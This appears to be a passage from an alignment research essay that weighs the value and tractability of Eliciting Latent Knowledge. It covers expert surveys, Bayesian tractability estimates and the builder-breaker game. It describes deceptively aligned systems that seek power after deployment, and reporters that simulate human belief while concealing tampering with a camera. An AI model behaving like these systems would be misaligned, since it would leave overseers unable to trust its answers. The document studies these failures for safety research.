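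The comparison can also fail without manipulation. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, in a way that was hard to notice from outside, an average over possible atmospheres would treat madness as the normal result of careful thought. The proposed fix is to favour conditions close to the ones people are adapted to, but then the system has to judge which changes in the environment are dangerous.

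The argument makes it plausible that a reporter can stick to plain facts and still supply the information needed for step 3, but it doesn't show that the scores would be good. Delegation and protection against manipulation require separate work, and doubts about them should lower $r$.

### Help with deceptive alignment

The Cakey plan covers only outer alignment, so it wouldn't rule out a *deceptively aligned* system, which maximises its reward during training but seeks power once deployed. Christiano and colleagues think the techniques that solve ELK would probably apply directly to this problem. In both cases, honest and dishonest models earn the same score in training, so developers need a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training objective that favours the honest one. Christiano and colleagues also suggest using imitative generalisation to learn what the deceptive agent would know,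 so that nobody has to train the agent itself.

Telling a direct translator from a human simulator in ELK has the same form as telling a cooperative system from one that is waiting for its chance, but a solution to one problem may not carry over to the other. In ELK, researchers can compare the translator with the simulator and look for a difference, such as how much computation each one needs. A regulariser that exploits this difference might not help separate the cooperative system from the one that is waiting.

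A deceptively aligned system does its own optimisation, and Christiano and colleagues are pessimistic about solving ELK for such models without further research. It seems safer to treat help with inner alignment as a possible bonus than to count it towards a solution's value.

### Other routes, and the value of partial results

Christiano and colleagues describe why optimists seem to think that $o$, the chance that things go well without a worst-case solution, is high. Some expect ELK to be easy in practice, perhaps because a reporter trained on easy questions keeps answering honestly when the questions get hard. Others expect people to get by with weaker AI systems, trained on tasks that people can break into pieces they understand. Those systems could then help solve alignment for stronger ones. If either group is right, $o$ is high and a worst-case solution adds less.

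In the conversations that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" reports, nobody thought ELK would be a real problem in practice but fine to leave unsolved. In its example, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and nobody can tell whether it will produce nanodrones designed to kill everyone. The example is a good reason to think people need honest answers from somewhere, but a weaker reason to think they need a method that works in the worst case.

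Partial results could help both groups of optimists. If researchers know where the best training methods break down, they know what to measure as models improve. If the simple method starts to fail, they will already have alternatives to try. People who rely on weaker systems would learn which tasks they can't safely hand to a model trained only on final results. And if AI systems will do much of the later alignment research, people who have already done some of it will be better able to delegate the work and check it. These benefits raise $o$ in the formula and, unlike those of the Cakey plan, don't require all the other steps to succeed.

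The value of solving ontology identification is less clear. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether it made up 5% or 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty, because they didn't yet know whether their approach to predictors that learn internally would work or whether there were other hard cases.

However, if ELK requires both ontology identification and everything else, solving only one of them doesn't give a working reporter, so a share of the difficulty isn't an equal share of the value. The percentage is more useful as a hint about where the bottleneck is. If ontology identification were 5% of the difficulty, it would resemble A, and extra progress on the rest of ELK would be worth more. At 50%, ontology identification would itself be a bottleneck.

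### Ratings of many areas at once

Several groups have rated long lists of research areas instead of working through a single plan from start to finish. Their ratings are quick to compare, but they depend on assumptions about how the areas fit together.

In 2020, Andrew Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much it would help prevent AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. Truthful reporting was not among the ten. Accountability and interpretability (making a model's workings understandable) each got 8. Learning human preferences and robustness to unfamiliar data each got 1, mainly because companies already have strong incentives to work on both. Critch also rated how neglected each area was and how much it would teach the researcher, but not how tractable it was.

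Critch believes that aligning a single system with a single user is not enough for safety, because the world will contain many people and many AI systems. In his view, single-system alignment is something like A, a required part that companies will probably provide, and governing the interactions among people and AI systems is more like C. Someone who expects companies to fail at alignment would rank the areas quite differently, even if they agreed with him about what each area involves.

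Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in a post from their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, gave research areas up to three dots on each of importance, neglectedness and tractability. They listed only problems that suit experiments on machine-learning models and that researchers can study without making AI more capable in general. Honest AI, which for them includes finding out what a model holds to be true, got three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. They argued that honesty would make deception much harder, and that operators could ask an honest model about its real plans.

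All four of their alignment areas got three dots each for importance and neglectedness, so those ratings don't help anyone choose between the areas. Only the tractability ratings differed, with one dot for automating research in moral philosophy and two for each of the other three areas.

Hendrycks and Woodside list criticisms that are more informative, although they don't necessarily agree with all of them. One is that selecting strongly for models that are both powerful and honest might produce models that tend to seek power but don't know it, so their honest answers would give no protection. This is a reason to rate honesty as less important, and the three dots don't reflect it.

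The largest of these exercises is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate areas of AI reliability and security, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Among those who gave their background, roughly half worked in academia, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits. The list had 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them.

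They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- *Importance:* solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars of economic damage.
- *Tractability:* about 10 million dollars of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

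O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25, then ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement. The top area was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow (21.25), followed by evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (20.22). Areas in the theory of deep learning scored lowest, and the study of how training moves through the space of possible models came last (4.67).

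The areas closest to truthful reporting were spread widely:

| Area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 6 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
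| Iterated distillation and amplification | 47 | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) tied for 19th in importance but ranked 39th overall because of its tractability score. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability, and suggest that such areas need longer and larger research programmes. Respondents thought testing whether models deceive was more tractable than getting them to reveal what they know.

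The survey's definition of ELK was much looser than ARC's, covering any method for revealing hidden knowledge in a model, whether or not it works in the worst case. If respondents scored the problem as the survey described it, their scores are weak evidence about ARC's harder problem. The two-year limit also disadvantages theoretical work that would take longer to give measurable results.

### How far to trust the ratings

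Small differences in rank mean little. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. If one of ELK's eight raters had given it one more point for tractability, it would have risen from 39th to 33rd. Different people also rated different categories, so an area may rank low because its raters were stricter.

The raters may have been biased towards their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and because the responses were anonymous, they couldn't check whether people favoured their own work. They encourage readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

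The promise score is also partly arbitrary. The gap between "neutral" and "agree" has no natural size, and the scale could just as well run from 0 to 4, which would lower every average by one point before the multiplication. The published ranking places research on how language models reason 12th and research on evaluation methods 14th, but this change would put evaluation methods ahead.

O'Brien and colleagues' list of the 15 most promising areas contains the areas with the 15 highest promise scores. They say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both statements, but two of the 15 averaged less than that on tractability, at 3.86 and 3.50.

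Some evidence from elsewhere supports the broad pattern that important work is often hard to do. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a paper that the security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. Many of the priorities they judged most important also ranked among the hardest to carry out, while the most cost-effective ones were basic shared resources and procedures. In the 2025 survey, too, several of the largest gaps between importance and tractability were in security. But the paper covers only AI security, so it can't confirm the scores for honesty research.

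Even a large and careful survey of this kind would leave out the dependencies between areas. A respondent who gives ELK a 5 for importance might expect the rest of the Cakey plan to work, or might value honest answers even if nobody uses them to build a reward. The average doesn't distinguish these views, although they imply very different values of $r$. A researcher can use the ratings to find areas they had overlooked and notice when their own estimate is far from other people's. If it is, they can look for the source of the disagreement by examining the assumptions in each step of the plan separately.

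## Putting a number on tractability

ELK's tractability score in the 2025 expert survey doesn't tell a researcher what a year of work on it would achieve. To work that out, it helps to separate three things that people call tractability:

- *Solubility* is the chance that the problem has a solution at all. Call it $s$.
- *Difficulty* is the total effort it would take to find the solution, if there is one. Call it $D$, in researcher-years.
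- *Marginal progress* is what the next unit of effort can be expected to achieve.

Fermat's last theorem was always provable, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it, and a year of work on it in 1700 would have had very little chance of success. Proofreading a long book also takes a lot of work, but every hour brings predictable progress.

Solubility depends on the exact version of the problem, so a researcher needs one $s$ for the practical version of ELK and a lower one for the worst-case version.

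### How the three factors multiply

Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, measure tractability as the share of a problem solved per proportional increase in effort. Defined this way, it fits together with the other two factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra researcher-year}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra researcher-year}}$$

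The fractions on the left are importance, tractability and neglectedness. The units in the middle cancel and leave what the researcher wants to know.

Suppose solving truthful reporting would raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points, the field has spent 200 researcher-years on it, and 1% more effort would solve 0.1% of the problem. One more researcher-year is 0.5% more effort, so it would solve 0.05% of the problem and raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.015 percentage points.

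80,000 Hours uses expected values to measure tractability, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. This makes it meaningful to speak of solving 0.05% of a problem that people either solve or don't. The organization's scoring table runs from problems where doubling the effort would solve everything to problems where it would solve 0.01%.

All three factors have to describe the same problem. In *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations with this framework, Lizka (2025) warns against using a broad version of a problem for importance and a narrow one for neglectedness. For example, an estimate shouldn't count the benefits of truthful reporting achieved by any method but only the effort of researchers who say they work on ELK, because interpretability researchers may be working on the same thing under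 another name.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much effort ELK would take, even to the nearest factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) offers a way to estimate tractability anyway. It assumes that a problem stays unsolved until the total effort on it reaches $D$, and is then solved. Because $D$ is uncertain, the chance of success rises gradually as effort increases.

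If researchers don't know the scale of the difficulty, they have little reason to favour one doubling over another. $D$ is then about as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 200 and 400, or between 400 and 800. In other words, it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Such a distribution needs limits, so let the range run from the effort spent so far, $z$, up to some maximum $y$, and let $R = y/z$. If the problem is soluble, the chance of solving it by the time total effort reaches $e$ is the share of the logarithmic range covered by then:

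$$P(D \le e) = \frac{\ln(e/z)}{\ln R}$$

For the next doubling, $e = 2z$. Multiplying by the chance that the problem is soluble gives

$$P(\text{solved by the next doubling}) = \frac{s \ln 2}{\ln R}$$

| Range $R$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The estimate isn't very sensitive to $R$. Assuming that a problem might take a million times the effort so far, rather than 1,000 times, only halves the estimate. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1, however, makes it ten times smaller.

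Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test: someone this uncertain shouldn't put more than 30% probability on any tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years. With $s = 1$ and $R = 1{,}000$, each tenfold range gets 33%, which is close to that limit. With $R = 30$, one tenfold range would get 68%, so anyone who chooses $R = 30$ is claiming to know a good deal about the difficulty.

For a single extra researcher-year, the chance of success is about

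$$\frac{s}{z \ln R}$$

Here $1/z$ is neglectedness and $s/\ln R$ is tractability. Cotton-Barratt reached a similar formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, also from 2014. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he took the match as some evidence for it. His version adds a term, $\theta$, for whether success is plausible at the current level of effort. For example, sending people to other stars may be possible, but another year of work now has almost no chance of achieving it, so $\theta$ is close to zero.

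His example is nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends 5 billion dollars a year on it, that a solution would be worth 1,000 billion dollars a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what has been spent so far. This gives a benefit of about 22 dollars for each dollar spent. If the same chance of success required 10,000 times the spending so far, the benefit would still be about 11 dollars. With the original 100 times but a 5% chance of success, it would be about two dollars.

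### Best guesses and deadlines

Using a best guess for $D$ instead of a range can make a team's chances look much better than they are. Suppose a field has spent 100 researcher-years on a problem, the best guess for $D$ is 150, and a new team could bring the total to 200. The best guess implies that the team will solve the problem. But if the range runs from 100 to 100,000, the team has at most a 10% chance. Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, thinks people make a milder form of this mistake about AI alignment when they expect one extra push to decide whether the problem gets solved. He recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that you probably won't make the difference, but a small chance of doing so can still justify the work.

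If a solution only helps before a deadline, the level of effort to use in Moorhouse's model is the total everyone will have spent by then. Suppose a field has spent 100 researcher-years, will reach 1,000 before the deadline anyway, and faces a problem with $s = 0.5$ and a range from 100 to 100,000. Using today's total, an extra researcher-year adds 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success. Using the total at the deadline, it adds 0.007. A problem that looks neglected today may be a much worse choice if hundreds of people are about to start on it.

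A subtler mistake is to estimate importance and tractability separately and multiply the averages. Moorhouse imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One is practically impossible and pays 1,000 dollars, and the other is trivially easy and pays one dollar. An hour spent on the puzzle is worth less than a dollar, but multiplying the average prize (about 500 dollars) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives 250 dollars.

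Truthful reporting may have the same structure, because a solution is easy to find but adds little if ordinary training already produces honest reporters, and is valuable but hard to find if it produces human simulators. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, with these invented numbers:

| Case | Solved by the next doubling | Value of a solution | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest by default | 40% | 2 points | 0.8 points |
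| Human simulator by default | 2% | 30 points | 0.6 points |
| Average of the two cases | 21% | 16 points | 0.7 points |

Multiplying 21% by 16 points would give 3.4 points, almost five times too much. Calculating the final result for each case before averaging avoids this error.

### Do most problems lie within a hundredfold range?

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that tractability usually varies by no more than a factor of 100, much less than people assume. He starts from a typical problem, with a 10% chance that the next doubling of effort solves it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he would expect much better odds than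 10% of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. At the other end of the range, a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, but people rarely find an important, neglected problem that is so easy to solve.

The formula shows why the range is narrow. With $s = 1$, a 1% chance per doubling means $D$ is spread over 100 doublings, so the hardest possibility takes about $10^{30}$ times as much effort as the easiest. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about a research problem. For problems that are certainly soluble and within reach, differences in $R$ alone would rarely change tractability by more than a factor of ten. Larger differences come from problems that may have no solution or that nobody can start working on.

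Kwa makes exceptions for both. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Some people see alignment this way. A commenter on the post notes that Rob Bensinger described the view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as not seeing "a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If that is right, the hundredfold range doesn't apply to alignment as a whole, though it might still apply to a subproblem that people know how to attack.

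Kwa also assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. Some evidence supports this in fields that contain many separate problems. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly constant while spending has grown exponentially. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones, where each doubling achieves more than the one before. Alignment is a young field, so assuming logarithmic returns may understate what early work achieves. But Wagner-Döbler measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, and Cotton-Barratt isn't sure how good a measure that is.

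Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for a single problem when we know little about it, but any real knowledge of the problem can override them. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Increasing spending from one million dollars to two million obviously wasn't going to get a vaccine to billions of people, but increasing it from 100 billion to 200 billion might have. Knowing a solution method also changes the estimate. If people already have a slow way to solve a problem in 100,000 researcher-years, $D$ can't be higher than that, and much of the probability is at exactly that figure.

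The most serious difficulty in choosing a subproblem is deciding where to draw its boundaries. Another commenter imagines a researcher who solves alignment after 20 years. On any given day, "solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow" describe the same work, with the same effort already behind it. The second goal is worth far less but is almost certain to be met, so its tractability must be far higher. Kwa replies that his argument doesn't apply to someone who knows alignment will take 20 years, because they are no longer ignorant of its difficulty. That is fair, but researchers often choose a subproblem because they know roughly how big it is.

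The hundredfold rule can also favour broad problems unfairly, as Lizka shows. Suppose alignment is worth 1,000 times as much as the single-question reporter and is equally neglected. Under the rule, alignment is at most 100 times less tractable, so it must be at least ten times better to work on. But a researcher who picks "alignment" might spend the first year on the single-question reporter anyway, and the broader name doesn't make that year more productive. Lizka recommends comparing problems of similar breadth and counting only the part of each that people can affect with the methods they have. The rule is therefore safer for comparing ontology identification with low-stakes alignment than for comparing either with alignment as a whole.

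### What failure should change

Years of work without a solution are evidence that the problem is hard, or that it has no solution. Let $f$ be the share of the logarithmic range that researchers have covered without success. If the problem is soluble, the chance of having failed so far is $1 - f$. If it isn't, failure was certain. By Bayes' rule, the new chance that it is soluble is

$$s' = \frac{s(1-f)}{1 - sf}$$

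Take $s = 0.5$ and $R = 1{,}000$. Three doublings cover $3\ln 2/\ln 1000$, or about 30%, of the range. If all three fail, then

$$s' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.30} \approx 0.41$$

The table continues the calculation for a field that had spent 100 researcher-years at the start.

| Failed doublings | Effort so far (researcher-years) | Chance it is soluble | Chance the next doubling solves it | Chance the next researcher-year solves it |
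|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 5.0% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 3 | 800 | 41% | 5.9% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 28% | 7.2% | 1 in 62,000 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 9% | 8.8% | 1 in 390,000 |

Each time a doubling of effort fails, the problem becomes less likely to be solvable, but the next doubling becomes slightly more likely to solve it, because the maximum stays at 100,000 researcher-years and less of the range remains. But each doubling also takes twice as many researcher-years as the last, so the value of one more researcher-year falls steeply.

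The rise in the fourth column depends on trusting the maximum, and people who keep failing usually raise their estimate of it. Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which has no maximum. Under it, a soluble problem always has the same chance of being solved by the next doubling. If that chance is 10% and $s$ starts at 0.5, three failed doublings reduce the overall chance for the next one from 5% to 4.2%. A researcher with no good reason for the maximum should expect something closer to this decline.

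So far the calculation treats all effort as one pool, but researchers try particular approaches, and a failure may only show that the approach was bad. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models this by assuming that each approach is either valid or flawed and that the problem is either easy or hard. A flawed approach never works, and a valid one works sooner if the problem is easy.

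Suppose half of all approaches are valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year spent on a valid approach succeeds with probability 80% if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. After a failed year, the chance that the approach was valid drops from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%.

If the researcher then tries four more approaches for a year each and they all fail, the problem is 88% likely to be hard. On a hard problem, one failed year is only weak evidence against an approach, so the chance that the first one was valid goes back up to 41%. This is why the best strategy in Wu's model alternates between new approaches and ones the researcher had abandoned. If the researcher knew the difficulty from the start, returning to an abandoned approach would never make sense.

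### Evidence for an estimate

The formulas need a value for $s$ and a plausible range for $D$, which alignment researchers mostly estimate from four kinds of evidence.

**Past progress** is the most obvious evidence of tractability, but the number of results matters less than whether any reached the hard part. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single sub-question may carry nearly all of a problem's difficulty. Suppose a problem has ten parts, and nine have been finished at one researcher-year each. The tenth could take anything from one to 1,000 researcher-years, spread evenly on a log scale. Although 90% of the parts are done, there is a 68% chance that the last one takes longer than the other nine together. Soares argues that alignment is in this position, with most work missing the hard part.

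A lack of past work is also ambiguous. Easy discoveries may still be available, or other people may have tried and given up without publishing, so it is worth asking around before setting $z$ close to zero.

**Good feedback** lets researchers find out quickly and reliably that an idea doesn't work. Someone who can test an idea in a week can try about fifty in a year, compared with two if each test takes six months. A failed test is also stronger evidence against an idea when a valid idea would probably have passed. In the example above, an approach that has failed for a year has a 17% chance of being valid if the problem is known to be easy, and 44% if it is known to be hard.

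ELK does well on speed because researchers can often reject a proposal on paper. Experiments are harder to interpret. Experimenters have to use questions whose answers they know and pretend they don't know them, and a method that works on those questions might not work on the real problem.

Researchers also look at whether they can **state failures concretely**. People who disagree about an ELK proposal can argue about whether training could still produce the human simulator. "Make the system corrigible" is harder to work on if people can't agree on what counts as failure. Stating a failure concretely makes it easier to learn from each attempt, but it doesn't show that a solution exists. If one proposal after another fails in the same way, $s$ should go down.

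The last kind of evidence is **similar problems that people have already solved**. 80,000 Hours counts a good track record in a related area as a reason to expect progress, even without direct proof that a new project will work. The comparison has to include whatever makes the new problem hard. Developers can train models to answer many questions correctly when people can check the answers, but that is weak evidence about ELK, which is hard because people can't check them. The same applies to negative results. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. This lowers the estimated chance of success for methods that use only such feedback, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that look inside the model.

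### Two ways to be too optimistic

A problem that is easy to start may be hard to finish. A researcher could build a reporter for a small version of the SmartVault, train it on cases that people can label, and soon have a system that answers nearly all of them correctly. A human simulator would do just as well on those cases, so the result wouldn't show progress on ELK. Before counting an early success as evidence that a problem is tractable, a researcher should ask whether the success would have been just as likely if the problem were insoluble.

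People also tend to overrate their own research agenda, and this can happen even if they are honest and unbiased. Suppose ten problems each have a 5% chance of being solved by the next doubling, and a researcher's estimate for each is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. At least one estimate is almost certainly too high, so the researcher chooses a problem that seems to have a 15% chance when the real chance is 5%. The same selection happens across a field, because the people working on a problem are mostly those who thought it was promising.

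80,000 Hours tries to correct for this by starting from the assumption that a project isn't very effective and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Lizka worries that these calculations are often just their author's opinion in numerical form. One of her checks is to picture what doubling the effort would mean in practice and where the work would go. If a researcher can't say what the next ten people would do, the formula's answer is probably too high. Writing the estimate down before starting, as ARC did with its chances of solving ELK, also helps because people can then compare it with what happens.

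Another of Lizka's checks is to change several inputs at once to reflect a different view of the problem. An optimist about ELK might choose $s = 0.8$ and $R = 100$, which gives a 12% chance that the next doubling solves it. A pessimist might choose $s = 0.1$ and $R = 1{,}000{,}000$, which gives 0.5%. The estimates differ by a factor of 24. Disagreement about the range accounts for a factor of three, and disagreement about whether ELK has a solution accounts for a factor of eight. Evidence about solubility would therefore narrow the gap most, and some of it takes little work to get, because a researcher can look for a counterexample before building anything.

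## Testing the estimate by attacking the problem on paper

Before spending years on a subproblem, a researcher can spend a few weeks trying to solve it on paper and see how the attempts fail. Christiano and colleagues do this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. One person can play both roles.

### The rules

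A round of the game on ELK goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason about the vault.
3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, and can ask the breaker for more detail in order to look for contradictions.

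If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new method. The hope is to find a method that looks sound on paper and is ready for experiments. It would also be useful to find a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and casts doubt on whether ELK is possible.

The breaker has to describe a case in which the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. The case must be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. In the main test case, both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*, which are diagrams of variables, such as "the diamond is in the room" or "the voltage on this wire", with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Given the footage so far and the planned actions, a Bayes net yields probabilities for all the other variables. No real neural network would be this tidy, but Christiano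 and colleagues see no reason why tidy reasoning should force a reporter to lie, so they reject any method that fails here. They also reject a method if training an AI with it takes much more computation than training the same AI without it.

Players leave most details vague, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, but they must be able to fill them in. Christiano described the approach earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*, and one of his examples shows why this rule matters. In his failure story, an AI simulated the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He changed the story so that the AI used a cruder model that was still unfamiliar to people, and the method he was testing still failed.

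### Why the method must work in the worst case

A method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon after AI passes that level. Christiano and colleagues worry that there would be little warning and too little time to develop a replacement, so they want a method that works however far developers scale up their models.

This is a much higher standard, and Christiano accepts that it may be impossible to meet. But it lets researchers test ideas quickly on simplified examples, which might make the problem easier to work on than the practical one. In *My research methodology*, he explains that it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it would behave in practice. Researchers also don't need to know what future AI systems will look like, because they have already considered a wide range of possibilities.

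His optimism about finding a solution comes partly from a comparison with mathematics and theoretical computer science. He thinks people who work on theoretical problems surprisingly often either solve them or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even work on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, has produced results about why it is so hard to settle. The comparison is weaker for alignment because, as he admits, its problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", unlike that of P versus NP. Two researchers can disagree about whether a failure story is plausible.

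Critics also say that the failure stories involve unrealistically simple models. Christiano replies that he hasn't seen any alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated. A messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but people are less likely to understand all of it.

These arguments are better reasons to expect quick feedback than to expect a solution. Rejecting fifty methods a year doesn't help if no possible method works. A method that fails on paper might also succeed in practice, if training never produces the breaker's case. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel.

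### Looking for better training data

The simplest method, training the reporter on easy questions, fails because the direct translator and the human simulator answer those questions identically. The direct translator infers the variables in the human's Bayes net from those in the predictor's, while the human simulator infers them from only the footage and the actions. The builder can respond by finding training data on which the two answer differently, or by adding a penalty that is larger for the human simulator.

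To get such data, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred security flaws that people could find. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

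The breaker answers with a more thorough human simulator that checks for all hundred flaws. It detects anything the operator could have thought of, and misses tampering only when the predictor misses it too, so the direct translator loses its advantage in training. But a powerful AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the thorough simulator wouldn't report that. The labels therefore have to reflect things that people in general don't understand, not just things that the labeller knows and the observer doesn't.

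AI assistants could teach people those things. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that techniques such as debate and amplification produce honest assistants that speed up science. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than an AI that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned could then take much more computation than training the predictor. So ELK would still be unsolved even if debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope.

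The builder can try to avoid this drawback with imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. This fails because of *ontology mismatch*. The best model for predicting footage may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might, for example, predict people's behaviour from laws of how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. People who adopted such a model could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

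They don't think this makes ELK impossible. They imagine aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of the program correspond to everyday objects might take only a few, and the correct match might be obvious once someone found it. However, they can't yet describe how people would recognise the match, and a naive search could produce a human simulator again, so trying to get better data runs into the original problem.

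### Penalising the human simulator

The other option is to add a penalty to the training objective. If both reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should produce the one with the lower penalty.

Penalising complexity is an obvious way to favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but it can fail when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. Let $h$ be the length of the simulator's description, and $t(n)$ the length of the dictionary for a predictor with $n$ variables. The penalty works as long as $t(n) < h$, but $h$ depends only on how people think, while $t(n)$ can keep growing with $n$. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The dictionary entry for "person" is short if the predictor represents the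 world as solid objects, longer if it uses molecules, and longer again if it uses atoms. At some point the human simulator becomes simpler, even if the reporter only has to answer that one question. A successful penalty must therefore keep favouring the direct translator as predictors get larger.

A penalty on computation time might do this, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to reason through the human Bayes net from scratch. The time saved could grow with the size of the predictor, but only if the training questions require hard reasoning. Otherwise, the simulator's work is again a fixed amount, and translating from a large enough predictor takes longer than simulating the human. Extremely hard questions may not help either, since both reporters could fail on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample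 much less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training questions might still give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

The builder can also exploit the fact that a direct translator works with only one predictor. The translator might detect a diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th variable with its 187th, which would give nonsense with a different predictor. A human simulator would work with many predictors, so the builder penalises reporters that do. But to avoid the penalty, a human simulator could store a description of the right predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. This takes little memory if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation might if it applies a few laws to many atoms.

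Finally, people could look for **inconsistency** between answers. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably giving the answers people would believe. Keeping false stories consistent across a vast number of possible cases might also take more work than telling the truth. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could give answers that look consistent to people, and that the work this takes depends mostly on what people can check, not on the size of the predictor. The team considers this argument far from conclusive, so some consistency check might still work.

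### One penalty worked through

The penalty on late variables shows how a promising idea fails. A predictor computes events roughly in order and produces the complete footage last. The direct translator can stop reading once the predictor has computed whether the diamond is gone, but the human simulator needs the complete footage. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for its own computation plus the computation the predictor needed to reach the variables the reporter reads.

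Suppose a predicted scene has ten moments, and each costs the predictor 10 units of computation. At moment 2, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place. At moment 4 the thief takes the diamond, and at moment 10 the screen rips and reveals an empty pedestal. Translation costs 15 units, and simulating a person costs 5. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reporter | Reads up to | Predictor's computation | Own computation | Penalty |
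|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Moment 4 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Human simulator | Moment 10 | 100 | 5 | 105 |

Both reporters give the correct answer, that the diamond is gone. A penalty on the reporter's own computation would favour the human simulator, which would score 5 against the direct translator's 15. The new penalty favours the direct translator, with a score of 55 compared with 105 for the human simulator.

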